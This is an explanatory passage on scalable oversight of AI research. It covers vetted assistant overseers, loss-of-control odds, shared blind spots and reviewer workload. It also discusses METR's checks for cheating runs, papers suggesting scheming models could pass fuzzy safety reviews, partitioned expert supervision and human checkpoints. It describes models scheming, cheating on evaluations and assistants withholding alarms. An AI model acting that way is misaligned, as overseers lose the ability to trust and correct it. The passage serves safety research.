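But those guards were AI models acting alone. A person who relies on an assistant has to trust it, and the newest assistant is no easier to trust than the system it would check. An older assistant that has been vetted is safer but less capable. If vetting takes six months, the assistant is always about 100 points behind at the illustrative rate. At METR's rate, it can handle tasks only about a third as long as those the newest system can handle. This constant gap is still much better than one that grows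 every year.

The vetting also has to work every time. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If each generation brings a chance p of losing control for good, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p) years.

With a new generation every six months, that takes about three years if p is 10% and 34 years if p is 1%. If an assistant improves as fast as the system, it can keep p from rising, but p also has to start very small.

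Better models may not produce proportionately better oversight. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a lack of institutional capacity is the main constraint on automated safety research, and that smarter models won't supply it. Some forecasters expect most safety research to happen in a period of 6 to 12 months when AI can do much of the work. An institution that isn't ready by then would waste much of that period, however good its AI models were.

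### Errors in common and hours in the day

An assistant's mistakes also tend to resemble the system's. Raters in earlier studies often repeated a model's errors after seeing its suggestions, and an assistant trained on the same data as the system can repeat its errors too. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes, of which 10 come from a blind spot it shares with its assistant. An assistant that catches 80% of the other 90 leaves 28 mistakes. Catching 99% of them still leaves about 11, nearly all from the shared blind spot. An assistant from another company would probably share fewer blind spots with the system, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

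The overseer's time is also limited. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, an assistant flags 1% of them, and a person needs five minutes to decide on each. The person then has 100 decisions to make, which take a little over eight hours. If the agent's output doubles, the assistant can flag only 0.5% of actions to keep the workload the same. A better assistant can do this by raising fewer false alarms. But once nearly all of its alarms are real, it can keep the workload from growing only by withholding some of them or deciding some itself.

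METR's evaluations depend on people in this way. Each involves about 1,000 runs. AI models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people then check the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of technical failures. With GPT-5.6 Sol, decisions about cheating changed the result by a factor of 24, so METR could hardly have left those decisions to another model.

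### Research without clear criteria

Assistants help most when people can quickly check what they say, but safety research includes a lot of work that nobody can check quickly. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could do this research honestly and still convince a company that a dangerous model is safe.

Many AI companies favour a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is not secretly pursuing its own aims, and people hand over more of the work each time. At every stage, someone has to combine the evidence into an overall estimate of the risk. Some of the work, such as writing code for an experiment, is crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether it succeeded. But much of it is fuzzy, and on some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether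 a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has real power, since nobody can safely give it that power to find out.

People make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that AI's mistakes will be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones people tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers don't know to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
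- Agents produce more research than reviewers can read carefully.
- The research may come to rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Agents also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, because they share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rest on the same unnoticed assumption. As an invented example, suppose a company initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, the papers would have looked just as reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then nearly 5%, about fifty times higher, even though no single paper contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to.

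Science usually corrects its errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover an error only by releasing a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues consider augmenting human reviewers by selecting and training better judges and giving them better interfaces. They expect this to help but call it "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement has limits. Debate and similar methods might do more, but they break a question into parts and work only if someone can combine the answers. That is hard when the answers are probabilities that depend on each other in unknown ways.

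The argument doesn't show how common such errors would be, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. But the argument weakens the case for relying on better assistants, because nobody can measure whether an assistant has improved at a task they can't score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying methods out in sandwiching experiments or on finished research projects that the AI has not seen.

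### The oversight gap

A capability gap alone doesn't make a system unsafe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the oversight gap in AI research and development, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A very capable system that made few mistakes might need less oversight than an error-prone one. But a system could also need more oversight as it improved, because it would produce more work and each decision about it would matter more.

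Augmentation raises what Chan and colleagues call oversight capacity, which includes people's time, tools and understanding of the work. Greater capacity doesn't automatically lead to more oversight. If an assistant halves the time a review takes, a company can review twice as carefully or release twice as much code. If automation frees researchers' time, they could spend it on oversight or on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

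Automation can also reduce oversight capacity if researchers lose skills they no longer practise or a company employs fewer of them. But AI agents leave far more complete records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no employee would accept.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. They suggest that companies start by tracking how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, and what AI systems have permission to do. Rechecking past work for what reviewers missed would take the most effort, but it would also be the most informative measure of whether an augmentation works, since a company can count the hours its staff spend on review without learning whether they catch anything.

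### Experts who only rule answers out

Another approach is to ask less of each overseer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that cross several fields, so no single expert knows the answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

The method works on multiple-choice questions, with one expert for each option. For each question, the researchers pick an expert at random and ask only whether that expert's option is correct. A "yes" gives them the answer, while a "no" only rules out one option. Ruling out options is enough to estimate an AI's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

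Take questions with four options. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the three wrong options, and the expert has ruled out one of those three at random. A third of the AI's wrong answers should therefore land on the ruled-out option. If 10% of all its answers do, it is wrong about 30% of the time. In general, with K options and a share q of answers that avoid the ruled-out option,

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

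Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

To match the precision of n full answers, the method needs n × (1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy) judgements, where K is the number of answer options. For an AI that is 70% accurate, that is nearly four times as many with four options and over twelve times as many with ten. The method may still be worthwhile, because saying "not my field" takes far less work than making a full diagnosis, and for some questions nobody can give the full answer. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between designs for an AI agent, which improved its performance.

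The formula also multiplies experts' mistakes. If 2% of the rulings in the four-option example wrongly excluded the right answer, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 66%. The method is also much better at measuring an AI's overall accuracy than at finding individual errors, since one "no" per question exposes only a third of them. A company could use it to decide whether a model is good enough to give medical advice, but a patient would want someone to check the particular diagnosis. Finally, the method needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, and a safety argument doesn't come with such a list.

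### Human checkpoints

A company can also reserve a few important decisions for people and leave the rest to machines, much as people using a proof checker have to inspect only the statement being proved. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this in social science. Their system divides a study among AI agents, but a person has to approve the research question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and publication.

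The experiment consisted of 280 complete runs on four datasets. In the main comparison of 200 runs, half used the checkpoints and half let the AI continue from stage to stage without approval. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for the agents they shared. Three experts judged the results.

| | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |
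| Data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| Credible strategy for showing cause and effect | 31% | 65% |
| Results consistent with the analysis | 29% | 78% |

The checkpoints account for only part of the improvement. The version that had them also used fixed, reproducible programs to prepare the data and run the statistics, while the other version let the AI write its own code. In the remaining 80 runs, which tested the two changes separately, each appeared to help.

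Some of the improvement probably also comes from people stopping bad studies instead of fixing them. Of the runs with checkpoints, 35% still had no credible strategy for showing cause and effect, yet only 16% counted as critical failures. Stopping a bad study is useful even if nobody fixes it, and may be the main purpose of a checkpoint in oversight.

The failure rate fell most on the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where it dropped from 88% to 16%. On a standard survey of older people, it fell from 64% to 20%. With only 25 runs of each kind per dataset, this difference is suggestive. If it holds up, it is encouraging for oversight, because people helped most where the AI probably had the least relevant knowledge.

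Zhu and colleagues also model mathematically how a researcher should divide their attention between checkpoints and general supervision. In their model, each doubling in the number of candidate outputs raises the best share of attention to give checkpoints by the same amount. If the number of outputs doubled every year, that share would rise steadily until it reached 100%. The experiment did not test this part of the model or record how long people spent at each checkpoint.

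Three decisions are little work for one study, but a company whose agents ran a thousand studies a week would need people to make up to 3,000 decisions a week, each requiring an expert who understands the study. The company could put checkpoints only on studies that affect whether it releases a model, but someone would have to identify them.
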